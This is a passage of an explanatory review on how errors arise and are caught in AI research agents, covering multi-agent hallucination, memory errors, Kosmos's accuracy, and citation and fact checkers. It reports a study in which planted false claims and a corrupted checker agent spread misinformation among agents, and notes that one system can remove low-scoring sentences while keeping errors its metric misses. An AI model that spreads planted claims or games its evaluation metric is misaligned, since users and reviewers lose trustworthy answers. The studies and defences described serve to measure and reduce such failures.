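Kosmos claimed that a group of proteins in the material around brain cells declines in Alzheimer's disease. Mitchener and colleagues had their data analysis agent test this claim five times on the original data. All five runs supported it, which makes a random coding error unlikely but doesn't rule out a flaw in the data or a mistake the agent makes every time. Five tests on a separate public dataset also supported the claim. These are stronger evidence because a flaw in the original data would probably not recur there.

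Agents that communicate can also persuade one another. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied groups of six agents that answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In each round, an agent received answers from the agents connected to it and could revise its own. In some runs Jamshidi planted false claims or corrupted the component that checked the agents' claims. These are the shares of claims that were hallucinations:

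| Condition | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Two agents promote the same false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| One agent introduces false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| The checker is corrupted | 8.9% | 16.4% |

Errors were rare but became more common when someone planted them. A faulty checker did the most damage, so it is risky to rely on a single agent to approve what the others write. One compromised agent did more harm than two, possibly because it introduced more false claims (2,720 versus 2,185).

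The hallucination rate also depended on how the agents were connected. With planted errors, it was 9.1% when agents formed a ring and 13.9% when a few agents had most of the connections. An orchestrator is similarly central in a research system. A defence that checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and excluded the worst ones lowered the overall rate under attack from 11.8% to 7.2%. The outside check alone lowered it to 8.9%, a larger reduction than either of the other measures achieved alone.

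The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because the paper's tables don't always agree. For example, another table gives a rate of 1.8% when nothing was planted. The tasks are also less like scientific work than those in *Hallucination Cascade*. Trivia questions usually have short, settled answers, and the agents exchanged answers for five rounds, whereas a researcher agent in AI-Q usually passes a note upward once. Jamshidi didn't test whether a retracted paper in a shared collection would act like a planted claim, but it might, since several agents could retrieve it and appear to confirm one another.

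### Errors from stored memory

An error in a lasting record can mislead every agent that consults it later. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides memory errors into retrieval errors, in which the agent fetches an irrelevant or nonexistent entry, and update errors, in which it wrongly changes or deletes an entry.

Many of these errors begin when an agent compresses a long history into a short entry and loses a detail. An agent may also merge two entries that look alike but differ in an important way, such as one on honeybees and one on bumblebees. When storage is limited, the system may discard information that it seldom uses. Lin and colleagues also describe retrieval that returns outdated entries because the index doesn't yet include the latest changes.

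In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested each stage of a memory system separately, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which stage failed. They built long conversations between users and an AI assistant, averaging 1,500 turns per user in one version and 2,600 in the other. They labelled about 15,000 facts that the system should store or update, and wrote about 3,500 questions that depend on them. They could then compare the system's stored entries with the correct ones before asking it any questions.

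One study found that existing memory systems produced and accumulated errors while extracting and updating facts, and that these errors carried over into their answers. In one example, a user who had disliked parrots reported a new fascination with them, but the system stored only the dislike. In another, the system still listed a user's health as good after the user had said it had become poor.

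These were personal conversations, and no study described here has measured how often the same errors occur in records of scientific findings, but the operations are similar. If Kosmos stored "imidacloprid reduces foraging" after reading a high-dose experiment, it would have to revise that entry when it found a trial at field doses with no effect. If it kept the old entry, it would plan its next tasks from a false summary even though it had read both papers correctly.

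Memory can also go out of date without any mistake by an agent. A system may correctly store a finding from a paper that the journal retracts a month later. Unless each entry records its provenance, the system can't identify which findings depend on the retracted paper.

### How accurate are Kosmos's statements?

Kosmos combines most of these risks, because its agents build on summaries in a lasting record. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues chose three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from them. The experts didn't receive the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

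| Type of statement | Supported | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The paper gives only percentages and the overall total, but these are the counts that fit them. The counts are small, so the accuracy for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the reports. When experts were unsure because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked the experts to decide, which may have changed some results.

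Unlike AI-Q's citation recall, these figures reflect whether experts judged a statement correct, regardless of the source Kosmos gave for it. A correct statement with a useless citation would count as accurate here but as an error in the test by Hirsch and colleagues. The 82.1% for literature statements therefore doesn't show that Kosmos cites better than AI-Q.

Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score for synthesis to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also found that Kosmos made claims that were too strong. In a study of mouse brains protected by cooling, for example, it correctly found changes in the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but then argued that cells were recycling these molecules rather than making new ones. The data couldn't show which was happening, because they included only the amount of each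 molecule present, not how quickly cells were making it.

Inherited errors could also explain part of the low score. Suppose a synthesis needs one correct result from data analysis and one from the literature. If errors in the two are independent, both are correct with probability 0.855 × 0.821, or about 70%. The observed 58% would then mean that Kosmos interprets correct results properly about 82% of the time, which is about as reliable as its reading of papers. Synthesis would score lower because it depends on more steps. With only 19 statements, this is only an illustration, but it suggests that better searches and analyses would improve the conclusions too.

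The errors take a lot of work to find. A typical Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives, each with about 25 claims drawn from eight or nine agent runs. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims in each narrative would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important. A scientist with limited time should start with the synthesis statements, which are the least reliable and usually contain the proposed discovery. Checking their citations isn't enough, because the cited paper and analysis can both be correct while the conclusion drawn from them is wrong.

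## Checking and correcting answers

A system or a reader can catch some of these errors before anyone relies on the answer. Suppose the ecologist's draft states that a high dose of imidacloprid reduced honeybee foraging by a third, and cites a 2019 paper. A check can establish that the paper exists, that the citation gives its details correctly, that a passage in it supports the sentence, or that the literature as a whole supports the sentence. Each of these takes more work than the one before, and a sentence that passes the easier checks may still fail a harder one.

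### Whether the reference exists

The simplest check is to open the link. Rao and colleagues, who counted invented web addresses, also wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call while it works. It requests the page and labels the address live if the page loads. If the server replies that the page doesn't exist, urlhealth uses the Wayback Machine to label the address dead or probably invented, as in the researchers' count. Any other result, such as a timeout or a block on automated visitors, leaves the address unclassified.

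The researchers gave three models this tool along with web search and had them answer 435 questions written by experts. The models could check and revise their citations several times. These are the shares of addresses that didn't open without and with the tool, and the share that it couldn't classify:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Unclassified, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
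| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The tool clearly helped, but more broken addresses remained than the third column shows. When the researchers tried 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applied to each model, about 2% of the addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude, and 1% of Gemini's, were dead but unclassified. In a second set of results in the paper, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses were dead or probably invented, though that figure may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped.

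A model can lower its rate of failed addresses by replacing a bad address or by deleting it, but deletion may leave the claim without a source. Some models also fail to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary run, the much smaller gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of addresses still failed, and 48 apparently invented ones remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A developer could prevent this by having ordinary software remove the failed addresses.

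### Whether the details are right

An address that opens may lead to a different paper from the one the reference describes. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, built a checker that compares the whole reference with published records. It searches Crossref (a registry of publications), Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the title, and searches the web if they return nothing suitable. It accepts a candidate only if the titles are similar enough by this measure:

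similarity = 100 × (1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|))

Here lev(a, b) is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn title a into title b, and |a| and |b| are the titles' lengths. Different papers can have similar titles. For example, changing "honeybees" to "bumblebees" in "Imidacloprid reduces foraging in honeybees" takes six edits, and the longer title has 43 characters, so the similarity is 86%.

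A language model compares the reference with the record and scores the match from 0 to 10. The software treats a reference that scores below 1.25 as invented, one that scores at least 7.25 as correct, and anything in between as a real paper with wrong details. Khajavi and colleagues chose these cut-offs using 190 references and tested them on another 792.

CiteCheck was tested on a set built from 982 real physics references. Of these, 356 were left unchanged, while GPT-4o mini altered details in 300 and rewrote the other 326 as plausible papers that don't exist. CiteCheck classified 88.9% of the test references correctly. The best model without this pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, classified 83.2% correctly.

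CiteCheck was much better at detecting invented papers (F1 of 98.3) than wrong details (81.7). F1 combines the share of flagged references that had the problem with the share of references with the problem that CiteCheck flagged. A search for an invented paper usually finds no close match, whereas a wrong author list can look like an acceptable abbreviation.

These figures may be too optimistic for everyday use, because a model was told to make the errors and 85% of the original references were on arXiv, where papers are easy to find. *CiteAudit* (2026) introduces a benchmark that combines fake citations constructed for testing with invented citations reported on OpenReview, a peer-review site. Rao and colleagues report that the CiteAudit system was 97% accurate on generated cases but only 90% on real-world ones. The two-stage BibTeX experiment showed that correcting a reference is fairly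 easy once a checker has found the right record.

### Whether a passage supports the claim

A system can supply a quotation with each citation so that software can check whether the quoted words are in the paper, though even an exact quotation may not support the claim. *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for questions about scientific papers, uses such a check and describes the difficulty of choosing a matching rule. Exact matching rejects genuine quotations when the PDF parser has changed a character. Comparing embeddings tolerates such changes but accepts invented quotations on the right topic. A rule that allows a few different characters would largely avoid both problems, but it might accept a dose with one wrong digit.

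Entailment checking directly tests whether a passage supports a sentence. An entailment model takes both and classifies the passage as implying the sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, a passage reporting that a high dose of a neonicotinoid cut honeybee foraging from 30 trips an hour to 20 implies that the dose reduced foraging, but not that neonicotinoids generally reduce it.

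Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built such a check into the writing process, which has three stages:

1. The generator drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. An entailment model compares each statement with the passages it cites, joined together, and the system deletes any statement that they don't imply.
2. The generator considers each passage separately. If it judges the passage useful, it answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks each statement in this answer, and the software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
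3. The generator combines the surviving statements from both stages, removes repetition and merges citations. Its instructions forbid changing their meaning, but no further entailment check follows, so an error introduced here would remain.

The researchers tested VeriCite with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of general questions. Compared with ordinary retrieval and citation, it raised average citation F1 by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model. For Llama 3 8B, F1 rose from 44.4 to 56.4. Average correctness changed by less than one point for every model.

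Removing the entailment check lowered Llama's citation F1 on one set of questions from 77.7 to 68.9, while correctness stayed at 41.6%. The check makes an answer match its sources more closely, which doesn't necessarily make the answer right.

The gain in citation quality may also be partly an artefact, because Qian and colleagues used the ALCE measures, which themselves rely on an entailment model. If that model and the checker miss the same errors, the system can remove the sentences that would lower its score while keeping those errors.

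None of the four question sets was built from scientific papers, where support can be harder to recognise. The passage about 30 and 20 trips supports "foraging fell by a third", but an entailment model has to do the division to recognise this. The evidence may also be in a table, or spread over two passages when the system has cited only one.

An LLM judge might handle such cases better, but it can be too strict. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on citations from computer science papers. GPT-4o accepted no wrong citations, but it accepted just 16–17% of the correct ones when given only the abstract of the cited paper, and 36–38% when given the full text. Small differences in terminology could make it reject a correct citation.

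Choi and colleagues therefore built CiteGuard, an agent that searches for evidence itself. It receives a sentence with its citation removed and looks for the paper that belongs there. It can search titles, abstracts and full texts, and it can request the sentences around the one it received. A citation would pass if the agent found the same paper.

On 130 computer science excerpts, CiteGuard found the original paper 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 as its model, at about half a cent per citation, and 45.1% of the time with GPT-4o, at 12 cents per citation. People found the original paper 69.2% of the time.

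CiteGuard's tests outside computer science were very small, covering 20 biomedical excerpts and 20 from physics and mathematics. Using the model Kimi K2, CiteGuard found the original paper for 28.3% of the biomedical excerpts and 55.0% of the physics and mathematics ones, compared with 59.7% of the computer science excerpts.

If CiteGuard fails to find the original paper, that is weak evidence of a bad citation, because several papers may be equally suitable. Its accuracy with Kimi K2 rose from 60.0% to 75.4% when it could suggest three papers instead of one, and human reviewers accepted many of its alternatives. A match also does not prove that the paper supports the claim, since the test assumes that the original authors cited it correctly. CiteGuard is probably more useful for suggesting replacements than for deciding which citations to delete.

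### Whether the body of evidence supports the claim

The ecologist's 2019 paper may support the sentence while five later studies contradict it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFact-Eval, an agent that checks claims by searching beyond the cited source. It takes the claim's context from the full report and runs several searches for relevant documents. It summarises each document, then goes back to it with detailed questions, for example about the dose. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again before reaching a verdict.

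The researchers tested it on 621 sentences from 15 deep research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Its verdicts were 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1, at about $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% accurate with GPT-5. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost with GPT-4.1 to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

Four older fact-checking systems, also running on GPT-4.1, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. About three fifths of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have scored slightly higher. Most of these systems judge claims from short search results, and they often rejected a true claim because no single snippet confirmed it.

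The test may favour DeepFact-Eval because experts revised the test's labels after reviewing verdicts from two versions of that agent. If they accepted a false verdict, the test would count the agent's mistake as a correct answer. On SciFact, an independent set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels. Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7% after examining the disagreements, but some verdicts that matched the labels may also have been wrong.

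Even a perfect search of the literature can't correct for negative results that journals never published.

### What a checker leaves behind

A checker's accuracy doesn't directly show how reliable an answer will be after checking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker judges both supported and unsupported claims correctly 90% of the time. It flags 90 of the unsupported claims, but also 90 of the 900 supported ones, so half of its 180 flags are wrong. It passes the other 820 claims, of which 10 (about 1.2%) are unsupported.

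The result is very different if 400 of the claims are unsupported, close to the share of GPT-5.2's claims that failed in *Cited but Not Verified*:

| | 100 unsupported claims | 400 unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 180 | 420 |
| Flagged wrongly | 90 (50%) | 60 (14%) |
| Claims passed | 820 | 580 |
| Unsupported among those passed | 10 (1.2%) | 40 (6.9%) |

If the software deletes flagged claims, the answer in the first column loses 90 good claims along with the 90 bad ones. Having a person check the flagged claims, or searching again for better sources, would save many of the good ones but take longer.

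Current checkers leave more errors behind than this example suggests. When DeepFact-Eval ran on GPT-4.1, about 14% of the claims it labeled as supported were not. Running the same checker again may not help much, because it could miss the same errors each time, likely including a changed dose or species.

### Recording the evidence during the work

A checker that receives only the finished report has to work out which evidence each sentence is based on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a research system should record this evidence as it works. The paper proposes a graph that connects source excerpts to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a strength from 0 to 1. With this graph, the ecologist could trace the foraging claim back to the passage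 with the trip counts and find the trial that contradicts the claim.

They suggest four measures of how easily someone can audit such a system:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete trail back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source implies the claim, according to an entailment score above a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
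- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The last is the most direct measure of whether the record is useful, but it requires a study with experts. Contradiction transparency is hard to measure because someone first has to find all the conflicts.

The strongest argument for linking each claim to its source passage early is that a later search for support can't show which passage the claim came from. An ordinary log doesn't show this either, because it lists only the searches an agent ran and the pages it opened. These links would also identify the claims that depend on a retracted paper.

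The drawbacks are extra storage, computation and delay. Rasheed and colleagues reply that tracing errors later takes more resources, and that automated checks of the graph take milliseconds per claim. That speed is plausible for confirming that a link exists, but judging whether the passage supports the claim takes another model call. The paper argues for a design but doesn't measure the savings in a working system.

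The links can also be wrong. If the model itself names the passage behind a sentence, that link may be post-rationalised, just like any other citation. An easier first step is to pass original excerpts between agents, as Hirsch and colleagues did with AI-Q.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

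### How much people catch

Expert checking is slower than automated checking and, without help, can be inaccurate. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check deep research reports on questions the specialists had posed themselves, in fields where each had published. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Rejecting all of them would have scored 84%, because the researchers had made 120 of them false.

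The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdict and reasons. In the first such round, the agent judged 73% of the hidden claims correctly. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, higher than either had achieved alone. They corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the claims after seeing a correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%. They corrected none of the claims that both they and the agent had gotten wrong at first.

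After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again, which could have been measured with a comparison group that didn't have the agents' help.

Building the full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work over four rounds, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 100 claims would take a full working week. The experts worked without the agents in the first round, which took about two thirds of their time on the test claims. Later rounds were quicker because the experts reviewed only disagreements.

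Better displays of evidence could make checking faster, but people may not use them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit text written by a language model, once with ordinary citations and once with an interface that matched each claim to evidence. The interface also marked unsupported claims and findings that the answer had omitted. The researchers trusted the model less after using the interface, but they kept about as much of its text as they did with ordinary citations. They found the interface cluttered and had limited time. The study measured how much text they changed, but not how many errors they caught.

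Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, had more success with a narrower task. They gave 15 students ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim and then rewrite it from memory. One interface sorted excerpts by whether they supported or contradicted the claim, and could also show evidence from the cited papers' own references. The other let the students question the same papers through a chatbot.

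An outside expert, who didn't know which interface each student had used, gave the revisions written with the sorted excerpts an average mark of 4.13 for correctness and 4.00 for faithfulness to the evidence. Revisions written with the chatbot averaged 3.07 and 2.87. Only one person graded the revisions, and the test covered just two claims. These students had been told to examine a single claim, while people using PaperTrail had a whole text to edit, which may explain why the extra evidence changed what people wrote in this study but not in the PaperTrail study.
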